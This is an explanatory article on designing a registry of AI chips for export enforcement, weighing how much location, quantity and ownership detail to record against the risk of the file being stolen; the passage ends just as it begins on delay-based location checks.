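# Data minimization and coarse granularity in compute registry design

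## What a compute registry records and what it is used to enforce

A compute registry is an official record of AI chips or chip clusters, their holders and their locations. Officials can compare its entries with shipping papers, satellite images or site inspections, and investigate any mismatches. Researchers and legislators have proposed several versions, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would permit one, but no national registry of this kind has a public track record yet.

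### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, though Google and others design their own. Data center operators usually buy the chips in servers of about eight, stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with a fast network. A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task, and the largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

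Chips of different generations differ so much in speed that the number of chips at a site is a misleading measure of its computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak rate of calculation by the H100's. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, so it counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, performs about 300 trillion and counts as 0.15. A site with 1,000 H100s, 500 B200s and 2,000 H20s therefore has 3,500 chips but only about 2,400 H100-equivalents.

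H100-equivalents based on peak speed don't account for memory. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak speed, but it runs large models considerably faster because its memory is larger and faster. If a registry records the model and number of chips, officials can recalculate the total later with a better formula, instead of having to rely on whatever formula the holder used to report a total in H100-equivalents.

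Governments care where chips are because chips are the scarce physical part of AI. Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it, but only a few companies can make the advanced chips needed to run a large one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the United States bars the sale of Blackwell chips to China and allows sales of the older H200 case by case. A sales ban does little to stop chips that are legally exported to one country from ending up in another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report of February 23 that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. Moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not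 allow is called diversion.

### The registry proposals and their fields

The proposals differ mainly in what counts as one entry, which may be a chip, a building or a cluster.

A chip ownership and location registry has one entry per chip, much as a vehicle register has one per car. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald recommended one in a 2023 report on smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In such a registry, the manufacturer opens the entry with the chip's serial number and model, the seller adds the buyer's legal name and the place of delivery, and each later holder reports a resale, a move or the scrapping of the chip. If the registry keeps old entries, it also holds the date and parties of every transfer. A manufacturer can hold much of this record itself. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that its "neocloud" customers outside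 the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

A data center registry has one entry per building. The European Union has had one since 2024, for energy policy. Operators above a certain power capacity report the owner and operator, the municipality, the installed power, and the yearly energy and water consumption. An entry shows who runs a 40-megawatt site in a given town, but not whether it holds AI chips or a bank's ordinary servers. A version for AI enforcement would have to add the model and number of chips, or at least their total in H100-equivalents.

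Each entry in a register of clusters is a set of connected machines. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies with very large clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Treaty proposals apply the same idea between states. Under a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025, governments would have to locate all clusters above a low size limit and bring them into monitored facilities. A treaty register would record the site, the operator, the chip models and quantities, and probably the speed of the network, because the network distinguishes a working cluster from chips in storage. Serial numbers matter less here, except where inspectors want to check that a country has not shown them the same chips at two sites.

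One of these types can supply data for another. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that a national record of exported chips could later help to verify a treaty, and wants Congress to make such a record compulsory for that reason. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal experience, but the point about reuse is sound. Reuse also has a drawback, because officials tend to add fields to a file when they give it a new purpose.

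### The record clause in the Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a registry now before a legislature is a clause in the Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's lead sponsor, offered a version of it as an addition to the House's annual defense bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). This version would let the Secretary of Commerce "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products" and include in it "the location and current end-user of each such product". Neighboring clauses would let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of exported chips, in whatever manner the Secretary thinks appropriate, and compel information from anyone in the supply chain, from the designer and the seller to the firm that guards the building that houses the chips.

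The text covers data center chips, and computers containing them, under the main US export classifications for advanced computing. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches, and it forbids reading the section as a reason to regulate chips inside the United States. The registry would therefore list American chips abroad, but not a cluster in Virginia or a cluster of Chinese-made chips anywhere.

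The clause leaves almost every design question open. It doesn't define "location", so a country, a city or a street address would all seem to satisfy it. It covers the "current" end-user but doesn't mention previous ones, so the Secretary could overwrite old entries or keep them indefinitely. "Each such product" suggests an entry for every chip, however small the holding. The text also doesn't address how the record should be stored. The Secretary must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risk when developing later, enhanced security mechanisms for the chips, and must ask for public comment on how companies should share information securely, but neither duty applies to the record itself.

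The record's precision would depend a good deal on another part of the text, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". The amendment accepts several. An on-site audit at the approved destination gives an exact address and a count. In a periodic attestation, a trustworthy company states that all its chips are accounted for, perhaps without giving an address. A location check by signal delay places the chip within an area of some size. The mechanism only has to show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that the Secretary names. That takes much less precise location information than the record clause would allow officials to request.

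The Secretary may choose whether to keep the record, which Rehman regards as a mistake. The June text is also softer than the House Foreign Affairs Committee version that Rehman quotes. The committee wanted a final rule that "includes" a duty to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Without the reports, a record of locations would become outdated unless the Secretary used the separate power to demand information.

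The clause is not yet law. Huizenga introduced the House bill on May 15, 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that has campaigned for it. Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks reported that the Senate managers' package of amendments would contain the Chip Security Act and two related bills (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Chinese embassy protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The same month, the House passed its own defense bill 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15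 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Semafor reported over the summer that the White House opposed the three chip bills.

The measures cleared most of their obstacles in December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg, wrote the next day that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed and that the combined House and Senate text might appear within the week. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not published it. Faisal describes the agreed chip security measure as location tracking or inventory monitoring and does not mention the record power. Only the final text will show whether the clause survives and how it is worded.

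### Five enforcement tasks

Officials would use a compute registry for quite different purposes, which require different data. Five of these purposes cover most of what proponents promise.

The Chip Security Act is mainly meant to detect the diversion of chips abroad. Suppose an exporter ships 512 chips under an authorization that names a company in Malaysia, and the registry holds the serial numbers, the approved country and the approved user. If an audit or a location check finds some of the chips in a third country, the country record is enough to detect the diversion. A change of user inside Malaysia is harder to detect, because the country stays the same and only the holder's name can reveal the change. Remote rental is harder still. A Chinese firm can use chips in a foreign data center over the internet, a practice that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the companion bills, is meant to stop.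 The chips never move and the holder never changes, so a registry without customer records has no sign of it.

A registry can help officials find undeclared clusters, even though those clusters are missing from it. Officials add up the chips that makers and resellers have delivered to a country, then subtract what holders there have declared and what has worn out. With 100,000 H100-equivalents delivered, 90,000 declared and 2,000 scrapped, 8,000 are unexplained. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how exact the declarations are. If 40 holders each round their total to the nearest thousand, the rounding errors alone give the sum a standard deviation of about 1,800. A gap of 8,000 is well outside that error, but a gap of 2,000 could easily come from rounding. The calculation also doesn't show where the missing chips are. To locate them, officials would look for buildings with the right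 power supply, which for 8,000 H100s is upwards of ten megawatts, and rule out the sites that operators have already declared. For that they need to know the declared sites at least by town, and in a crowded data center district probably by building.

An inspector needs the street address, the building and often the hall, since companies rent space in buildings they share with others. The list of serial numbers for that site is nearly as important. If the registry gives only a count, the holder can borrow chips from elsewhere for the day of the inspection. With the list, the inspector can check a random sample of the listed chips. If a tenth of them are gone, a sample of 30 will include at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time. Surprise also matters. Rehman objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which give a dishonest holder time to hide violations. The same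 objection applies if officials have to ask the operator for the address, because the request warns the operator.

Smuggled chips typically pass through several hands, and to convict anyone a prosecutor must show who held them at each step, when they changed hands and what the seller had promised about their destination. That requires the legal name of each party, the date of each transfer and the serial numbers that link the seized chips to the original sale. Location matters less, and the country at each step is usually enough. The current end-user's identity is nearly useless for this purpose, because that user is either the last buyer, who may be out of reach, or an honest firm that still has its chips. Huizenga's amendment would have the Secretary study ways to "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries", but a registry that overwrites the previous holder at each transfer would lose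 the record of those intermediaries.

Acting quickly against particular machines means, for example, stopping a shipment at a port or halting a cluster that someone is using for a forbidden purpose. Huizenga's text bars reading the section as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a set area) that could hinder the chip. Officials would have to act through the operator, the landlord, the power company or the local police. They need to know which machines are involved, who controls them and whom to call at any hour. They can send an order to a cooperative operator without knowing where the machines are, but a seizure requires a current address, since the machines may have moved since last quarter.

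The table lists what each task needs. No registry has published results, so the degrees of precision are judgments based on the nature of the work.

| Task | Fields | How precise the place must be | How precise the time must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting diversion abroad | Serial number; approved country and user; present country and holder | Country; the holder's name where the chip changes hands inside one country | Up to date within weeks or months |
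| Finding undeclared clusters | Chip models and quantities for every holder; deliveries by makers and resellers; capacity of declared sites | Country for the subtraction; town or building for matching against power data and images | All totals from the same date, perhaps quarterly |
| Sending an inspector to a site | Address; holder; serial numbers expected there | Street address, often the hall | Correct on the day of the visit |
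| Reconstructing past ownership for a prosecution | Serial number; legal names of all buyers and sellers; transfer dates; authorization papers | Country at each transfer | Exact dates, going back years |
| Acting quickly against particular machines | Serial numbers or cluster; whoever controls the machines; an emergency contact | Exact site for a seizure or power cut; none for an order to the operator | Correct within hours |

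Officials need exact addresses for inspections, seizures and, in crowded districts, the search for undeclared sites, but only for a few places at a time. Long histories are useful almost only for prosecution. The holder's name is useful for all five tasks, which makes it the hardest field to give up. A designer who wants to record less has to say which tasks will suffer and by how much.

The reason to record less is that a registry attracts thieves. It lists in one file who holds the most advanced chips, how many they have and where, which an outsider would otherwise have to piece together site by site. A thief who breaks in once can copy the whole file, and the officials who keep it may not notice.

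## What data minimization means and how to measure its benefit and cost

Data minimization means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. A thief who copies a compute registry learns less if it contains less data. The idea comes from privacy law, which defines it more exactly than everyday use does. Part of that definition protects the officials who have to work with the record.

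### The legal principle

Article 5 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets rules for handling personal data, and three of its principles matter most for a registry. Purpose limitation requires an organization to specify why it is collecting the data and forbids later uses incompatible with that purpose. Data minimization, in the narrow legal sense, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, treats a strict limit on storage time as part of minimization itself.

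The data a registry can justify collecting depends largely on how narrowly officials write its purpose. "Supporting export enforcement" would justify almost any field, while "detecting whether a chip has left its approved country" justifies a serial number, the approved country and the present country, but not a street address.

The word "adequate" means that a registry must collect enough data to serve its purpose. A registry that listed chips only by continent would collect very little, but officials couldn't use it to detect that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to China. It would fail the legal test, as would a registry that collected too much.

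The regulation protects "natural persons", meaning human beings, and a compute registry is mostly about companies. The regulation would apply directly only to a few entries, such as the name and phone number of an emergency contact. For everything else it is an imperfect analogy, because privacy law protects people partly from the organization that holds their data, whereas the main worry about a compute registry is that a foreign government will steal the file. A registry can borrow the regulation's test of necessity, but few of the rights it gives to the people in the file.

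Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is closer, because it isn't limited to personal data. In the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, authorities that apply the Act may request only data strictly necessary to assess the risk of AI systems and to use their powers. They must delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

The best precedent comes from arms control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the 1993 treaty banning such weapons, collects declarations from chemical plants that have trade secrets to protect. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, it must require only the minimum information necessary for the "timely and efficient" performance of its duties. Here too the wording includes a floor, since collecting so little that inspections became slow would not meet the standard. Inspectors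 may request only the information their mandate needs, and they may not record unrelated things they happen to see. By the same rule, an inspector counting chips in a shared data center would not record what a neighboring tenant had installed.

The OPCW also routinely gives member states the declarations they need to be confident that other members are complying. Each field it collects can therefore end up in many offices outside the organization, which is another reason to collect few fields.

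### Sorting the design choices

The designer of a compute registry has five main ways to limit what a thief learns. Officials can record a region instead of an exact site, set a reporting threshold below which holders need not list their chips, and delete records after a short retention period. They can also keep owners' names and chip locations in separate files and split the whole store into compartments, each with its own access rights.

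These choices work in different ways, and a scheme by the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman helps to classify them. Hoepman (2012), *Privacy Design Strategies*, derived eight strategies from data protection law, four of which concern the data itself. A booklet of the same title, Hoepman (2022), calls these four minimize, separate, abstract and hide. Minimizing means leaving out people or attributes altogether, or deleting them once they are no longer needed. Separating means keeping data in different databases or with different organizations. Abstracting means keeping a fact in less detail. Hiding means making data unreadable, or impossible to link, for people who have no legitimate reason to use it.

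Reporting thresholds and short retention periods minimize data. Recording a region abstracts the location, as in the booklet's example of recording a city of residence instead of a full address. Keeping names and locations in different files separates them and also hides the link between them, because a thief without the key that joins the files can't tell which owner belongs to which site.

Compartments are harder to classify. In the original paper, Hoepman says that access control is not separation, because it divides the people who can see the data but keeps the data together. The booklet treats need-to-know access as a form of hiding. By Hoepman's definition, compartments are separate if they are in different databases with different administrators, but not if they share one database with a different password for each department. An intruder who gained an administrator's rights to the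 shared database could read all of it.

Only thresholds, deletion and coarser locations reduce how much information the state holds. Separate files and compartments don't reduce the total, but they limit what a thief gets from one break-in. They aren't strictly minimization, although designers often discuss the two together because they serve the same purpose.

### How minimization differs from encryption, classification and perimeter security

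Encryption, secrecy classification and perimeter security all protect data that the state still holds. Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key. This protects the data on a stolen disk, but an intruder who takes over an authorized official's account sees whatever that official sees. Classification limits who may read a record and adds penalties for leaking it, which deters employees more than it deters a foreign intelligence service. Perimeter security, which includes firewalls, login checks and network monitoring, makes a break-in less likely.

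Suppose thieves have a 4 percent chance of copying the whole registry in a given year. Better perimeter security might cut that chance to 2 percent, while minimization might halve what the registry contains. Either would halve the expected loss, but if a theft happens, the state still loses the whole registry under the first option and only half as much under the second. The designer also knows what the registry contains, whereas nobody can measure the chance of theft with any confidence, and an undiscovered flaw in a firewall could make it much higher than 4 percent.

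This is an argument for both minimizing data and securing what is kept. The EU regulation lists security as a separate principle from minimization, and the OPCW's annex also requires secure storage and need-to-know access for the information that remains.

### An invented registry and its exposure

This and all later calculations use an invented registry that covers 20 regions. Every region has an identical set of 50 sites: one very large, nine medium and 40 small. To keep the arithmetic simple, every chip is an H100, so the number of chips equals the number of H100-equivalents.

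| Size of site | Sites per region | Sites in all | H100-equivalents in all | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 9 | 180 | 900,000 | 30% |
| 100 | 40 | 800 | 80,000 | 3% |
| Total | 50 | 1,000 | 2,980,000 | 100% |

Exposure is what someone learns from a stolen copy of the registry, or of part of it. A rough way to score it is to multiply four quantities:

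exposure = records × fields × precision × time span

Precision runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means every field is exact. Suppose the registry has 1,000 records, one per site, with four exact fields each (holder, address, number of chips, serial numbers), and keeps 12 quarterly versions. A thief who copies all of it gets 1,000 × 4 × 1 × 12, or 48,000 points. A thief who copies only the latest quarter gets 4,000, and one who copies the full history of a single region with 50 sites gets 2,400. The points are useful only for comparison.

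The score is lower when the thief can't link records. If names are in one file and addresses in another, the thief has a list of owners and a list of sites but doesn't know who owns which site. One can multiply the value of the owner-site pairs by the share the thief can match correctly. The two lists are still worth something on their own, so the score stays above zero even if the thief can't match any pairs.

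The formula also wrongly treats all records as equal. The 20 largest sites make up 2 percent of the records but 67 percent of the computing power, so a thief who copied only those 20 would have the most important part of the file. For most purposes, it makes sense to weight records by H100-equivalents. The time span needs a similar correction to reflect how often entries changed, because a thief learns hardly more from 12 quarterly entries with the same address than from one.

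The harm from a stolen record also depends on what the thief could learn elsewhere. A site with 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts, so a foreign government can probably find it from satellite images and press reports. Stealing its address would then add little to what that government knows, but stealing a list of its chips' serial numbers, or the name of a tenant who wanted to stay unnoticed, may add a lot.

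### Enforcement power

Enforcement power, the other side of the comparison, has three parts: how likely officials are to detect a violation, how fast they can find the chips, and whether they can prove the case. A design can improve one and weaken another, so the three don't combine into a single score.

**Chance of detection.** When officials check a random sample of chips against a list, the chance of detection follows from a short formula. Let *f* be the share of listed chips that are missing and *n* the number of chips that officials check. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is still in place. The chance that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

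1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips are missing and officials check 300, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, because the chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. As the invented registry shows, this chance depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the registry's size, as long as the registry is much larger than the sample.

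| Chips missing from the invented registry | Share missing | Chance that 300 random checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 29,800 | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 2,980 | 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 500 | 0.017% | 5% | about 17,900 |

Random checks are good at revealing large-scale diversion but poor at catching one small smuggler. They can also become less effective over time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training by inspecting samples of chips, points out that the samples must grow as chips become more powerful. A forbidden training run then needs fewer chips, so inspectors are looking for a smaller share of the total.

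Nobody knows the true share of missing chips. The research group Epoch AI counts allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, most of them unproven in court. That would be a tenth of the invented registry. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), compares smuggling to an iceberg because investigators see only the part that has been detected. Because officials can't look up *f*, they have to choose the smallest diversion they want to be able to catch and size the sample to match.

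The formula assumes that holders can't predict which chips officials will check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections at short notice and random times, with random samples inside the building. The formula also assumes that an inspector always notices a missing chip. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for servers already shipped to China. If half of the missing chips had replicas good enough to pass inspection, the 95 percent in the example would fall to 78 percent.

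The formula understates the chance of detection at very small sites because an inspector never checks the same chip twice. If one chip is missing from a site of 100, checking 95 gives a 95 percent chance of discovering that it is missing.

The cost of the checks depends on where the chips are. A random sample of 300 chips from the invented registry would be spread over about 100 sites. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* gives a planning figure of about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites, for a more demanding goal: a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of any one randomly chosen chip within six months. For the invented registry, that would mean about 2,500 inspections a year, costing roughly $7.5 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security now conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all kinds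 of controlled exports.

**Time to locate** is how long officials need to find the place once they know that chips are missing or that a site is suspect. If the registry leaves ten candidate sites and a team can visit two a day, the search takes up to five days and a little under three on average. With an exact address, the team goes there the same day. Smugglers can move a few hundred chips in a weekend, so a difference of days can decide whether officials find anything.

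To prove a diversion, prosecutors need to know who held the chips at each step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each advanced chip. The latest recorded holder would answer for any diversion, so prosecutors would have much less need to show who did what after the last recorded sale. This works only if holders had to report each transfer.

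A design that scores well on detection can still fail on the other two. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes random return requests, in which officials pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to ship those chips to a US embassy or consulate within a day or two. Officials need the serial numbers and the owners' contact details, but not street addresses. The sampling formula still applies, and nobody has to visit 100 sites. But if a chip doesn't arrive, officials still don't know where to send an inspector.

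### What officials don't hold

The FTC's *Start with Security* (2023), a guide for businesses by the US consumer protection agency, sums up the argument for minimization: "No one can steal what you don't have." This is true of a single file but less so of the information in it, which usually exists somewhere else too. In 2025 the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, defended the bill against charges of surveillance by pointing out that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This keeps the data out of a government database but puts it in company databases. If hundreds of operators each held their own part, a thief would have to break in hundreds of times to get it all. If one manufacturer's software tracked most of the chips, a single break-in could expose most of the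 data, and the country would gain little from keeping it out of a government database.

Officials also can't use data they don't hold. Avellar and Grunewald write that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Existing US files don't provide this, since license applications and export filings show how much a company has received over time, not what it has in the building now. But Avellar and Grunewald add that an inspector who knows only that a very large number of chips went to a company can still become suspicious on finding a building too small to house them. In such a case, a rough record is enough to start an investigation but not to finish it.

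Leaving data out of a registry does little harm if officials can get it when they need it. Requiring operators to reveal an address on request is nearly as useful as keeping a file of addresses, except for surprise visits. A government that has recorded too few addresses can correct the mistake in a few weeks by demanding them. But it can't recover the dates and names of past transfers if it has deleted its own records and let companies delete theirs.

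Minimization burdens officials every year, but it helps only if a theft occurs. If a missing field adds one working day to each of 200 investigations a year, officials lose 200 working days annually. The benefit depends on the uncertain chance that a foreign government would otherwise obtain a list of 1,000 sites, and there is no agreed price for that loss. The case for leaving data out is therefore strongest for fields that officials rarely use and can obtain quickly when they need them.

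## Recording a region instead of an exact site

Designers are most likely to leave out the street address, because only some enforcement tasks depend on it and the operator always knows it. If the registry records a region instead, officials can still do much of their work, and a thief who copies the file doesn't learn which building to watch or break into.

### Five levels of precision

Granularity is how finely a record states a fact, and for a chip's location five levels are practical. An address identifies one building. A metropolitan area takes in a city and its suburbs, usually some tens of kilometers across. A region might be a province, and the next level up is the country. The coarsest entry records only whether the chip is inside the area that its export authorization permits.

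| Place recorded | Spotting diversion abroad | Finding undeclared clusters | Sending an inspector | Reconstructing past ownership | Acting quickly against machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Metropolitan area | Works | Works where data centers are few | Needs a search or the operator's help | Works | Orders to the operator only |
| Region | Works | National totals; poor matching against power data | Needs a long search or the operator's help | Works | Orders to the operator only |
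| Country | Works | National totals only | Needs the operator's help | Works | Orders to the operator only |
| Yes or no | Works, but doesn't show where the chip went | Fails if the permitted area covers several countries | Needs the operator's help | Weak | Orders to the operator only |

Inspections and seizures become harder once the registry omits the address, but making the location even less precise hinders them only a little more. Diversion cases and prosecutions depend mainly on names and serial numbers, so they remain workable even if the registry records only the country.

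The yes-or-no entry limits what officials can prove and check. If a chip approved for Malaysia is recorded as "no", officials know that it left Malaysia but can't tell a court which country it went to. And if the permitted area is every country without a US arms embargo, officials can't subtract the chips declared in Malaysia from those delivered there, because the registry doesn't record which chips are in Malaysia.

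### Coarse records and coarse publication

Some databases, such as the EU's data center database, collect detailed entries but publish only coarse data. Under the European Commission's regulation of March 2024, operators report each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, including the municipality it is in. The public sees totals for each member state and for the Union, while the individual entries stay confidential.

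Publishing only totals protects operators from competitors and journalists, but not from someone who copies the underlying database, which has an entry for every site. What a thief can learn therefore depends on how much detail officials store, whatever they publish. Storing exact data and publishing totals preserves officials' full enforcement power but does not reduce the harm from a stolen database.

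Even the EU's stored entries locate a data center by municipality rather than address, but how much this hides depends on the place. Frankfurt has dozens of data centers, so a thief who knows only the city still has many candidates. In a village with a single data center, the municipality identifies the site.

### Hiding among k similar sites

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous medical data by matching birth date, sex and postal code against a voter list. In 2002 she proposed a test for this problem called k-anonymity, which requires every entry in a table to match at least *k* − 1 others in all the fields an outsider could look up elsewhere. With *k* = 50, the outsider can narrow an entry down to no fewer than 50 candidates.

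The thief could identify one site in each region of the invented registry with certainty, even though the registry seems to pass easily with 50 sites per region. The registry also records the number of chips, and an outsider can estimate a site's size from its power connection. If the thief already has a list of data centers and their rough sizes, they can match the stolen entry with 100,000 chips to its building, because each region has only one site that large. They would have to guess for the nine medium sites and the 40 small ones, and random matching gets one right in each group on average.

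| Size of site | Similar sites per region (*k*) | Correct matches in 20 regions | H100-equivalents located |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 20 | 2,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 20 on average | 100,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 on average | 2,000 |
| Total | | 60 of 1,000 | 2,102,000 of 2,980,000 (71%) |

Recording regions thus hides 94 percent of the sites but less than 30 percent of the computing power. A designer could hide the giant sites better by recording bigger areas for them. If each area consisted of five regions, every giant site would share its area with four other giant sites.

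Recording only a region would do little to hide the largest data centers, because anyone can find them. Epoch AI keeps a public database of these sites, compiled from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible in the images. A registry might as well record their addresses so that inspectors don't have to look them up. The tenant's name needs more protection than the address at these sites, because if the registry names a tenant in a region with only one giant site, someone who steals the registry can connect the name to that site.

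K-anonymity also doesn't hide a fact that all *k* entries share. If one state-owned company runs all 40 small sites in a region, a thief learns who runs each one without matching any entry to a building.

### Quantities in bands

Since size can give away location, a designer who makes the location coarser usually has to make the chip count coarser too. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals, such as phosgene, that have served as weapons or could help to make them but that industry also produces in large quantities. For these, a government declares the precise location of each plant site but gives its production only as a range:

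- 30 to 200 tonnes
- 200 to 1,000 tonnes
- 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes
- 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes
- above 100,000 tonnes

The exact output would interest a competitor more than an inspector. The boundary between bands at 200 tonnes is useful because sites above that level are open to routine inspection, so inspectors can tell from the band alone whether they may go there. For the more dangerous chemicals on Schedule 2, the treaty requires actual amounts.

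Bands help the invented registry only if they are wide. With edges at 1,000 and 10,000 chips, the giant site is still the only site in its band. With a single edge at 1,000, it joins the nine medium sites and *k* rises to ten. But then officials can't tell from an entry whether a site has 5,000 chips or 100,000.

Bands also distort the subtraction that officials use to look for undeclared clusters. Suppose they count each site in the band from 1,000 to 10,000 at its midpoint, 5,500. The 180 medium sites actually have 5,000 chips each, so officials would overstate the declared total by 90,000. That could hide 90,000 undeclared chips. Random rounding errors tend to cancel as the number of sites grows, but an error like this one grows with every site.

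Officials can avoid this problem by asking each holder for an exact national total and using bands only for the individual sites. The subtraction then works as before. A thief would learn how many chips a company has in the country but not how they are divided among its sites, unless the company has only one site.

### What the search costs

Suppose officials need to examine a particular chip, and the registry records only its region, which has 50 equally likely sites. They would need (1 + 50) ÷ 2, or 25.5, visits on average to find it. With an address, they would need one. At about $3,000 per visit, the cost implied by Grunewald's planning figures, the average search would cost about $76,500. A team that visits two sites a day would need almost 13 working days on average. Two hundred such searches a year would take 5,100 visits, more than three times the number of end-use checks the Bureau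 of Industry and Security now makes for all controlled exports.

The size field shortens the search for officials just as it does for the thief. Officials who know the size of the site need one visit to find a chip at a giant site, an average of five for a medium site and an average of 20.5 for a small site. The average over all chips is only 2.7 visits, because two-thirds of them are at giant sites. Diverted chips are probably not typical, though. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, and such firms are more likely to have a small site than a campus with 100,000 chips.

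These figures also assume that officials have a list of the 50 buildings. If the registry contains no addresses, they have to get the list somewhere else.

### On-demand disclosure

Under on-demand disclosure, officials can skip the search because the operator keeps the exact site address and must reveal it when they ask. The registry holds the operator's name, an emergency contact, the region and the serial numbers. If officials ran 200 investigations each year, at most a fifth of the hypothetical registry's 1,000 addresses would enter government files in that time, and officials could delete each one when the case closed.

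The main objection is that the question warns the operator, and a dishonest operator can then bring chips back from elsewhere or set up replacements. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers and that one of them, according to Avellar and Grunewald, posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while inspectors were there.

Much depends on how quickly the operator must answer. If inspectors are already in the region and the deadline is an hour, the operator has little time to move a few hundred servers. A standing right of entry, which the buyer accepts as a condition of the export license, prevents the operator from using that hour to dispute whether the inspectors may come in. American officials have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they would also need the host government's agreement.

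The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similarly short notice. When a member requests a challenge inspection, the inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so the convention offers a precedent for short notice but no evidence that it works.

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests that give the owner one or two days to deliver a chip, which is meant to be too little time to bring it back from another country first. They also suggest requiring a carrier such as FedEx or DHL to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

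Officials could also make an address request a weaker warning of a visit by sending requests often. If they demanded addresses from 50 randomly chosen operators every week and visited one, each of the 50 would know only that it had a 2 percent chance of a visit. But officials would then collect 2,600 addresses a year. They would have to delete the unused ones quickly, or they would soon have the full address file they had decided not to keep.

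A dishonest operator might also name the wrong building, one that happens to hold the right number of chips. To prevent this, the registry can require operators to commit to an address in advance. The operator combines the address with a long random number and deposits a hash of the two, a short code that anyone can compute from the original text but practically nobody can reverse. When officials later ask for the address and the random number, they recompute the code and check that it matches. Without the random number, a thief could compute the code for every known data center and look for matches.

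### Locating a chip by signal delay

These records rely on what operators report, but officials can check a coarse location remotely by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification.

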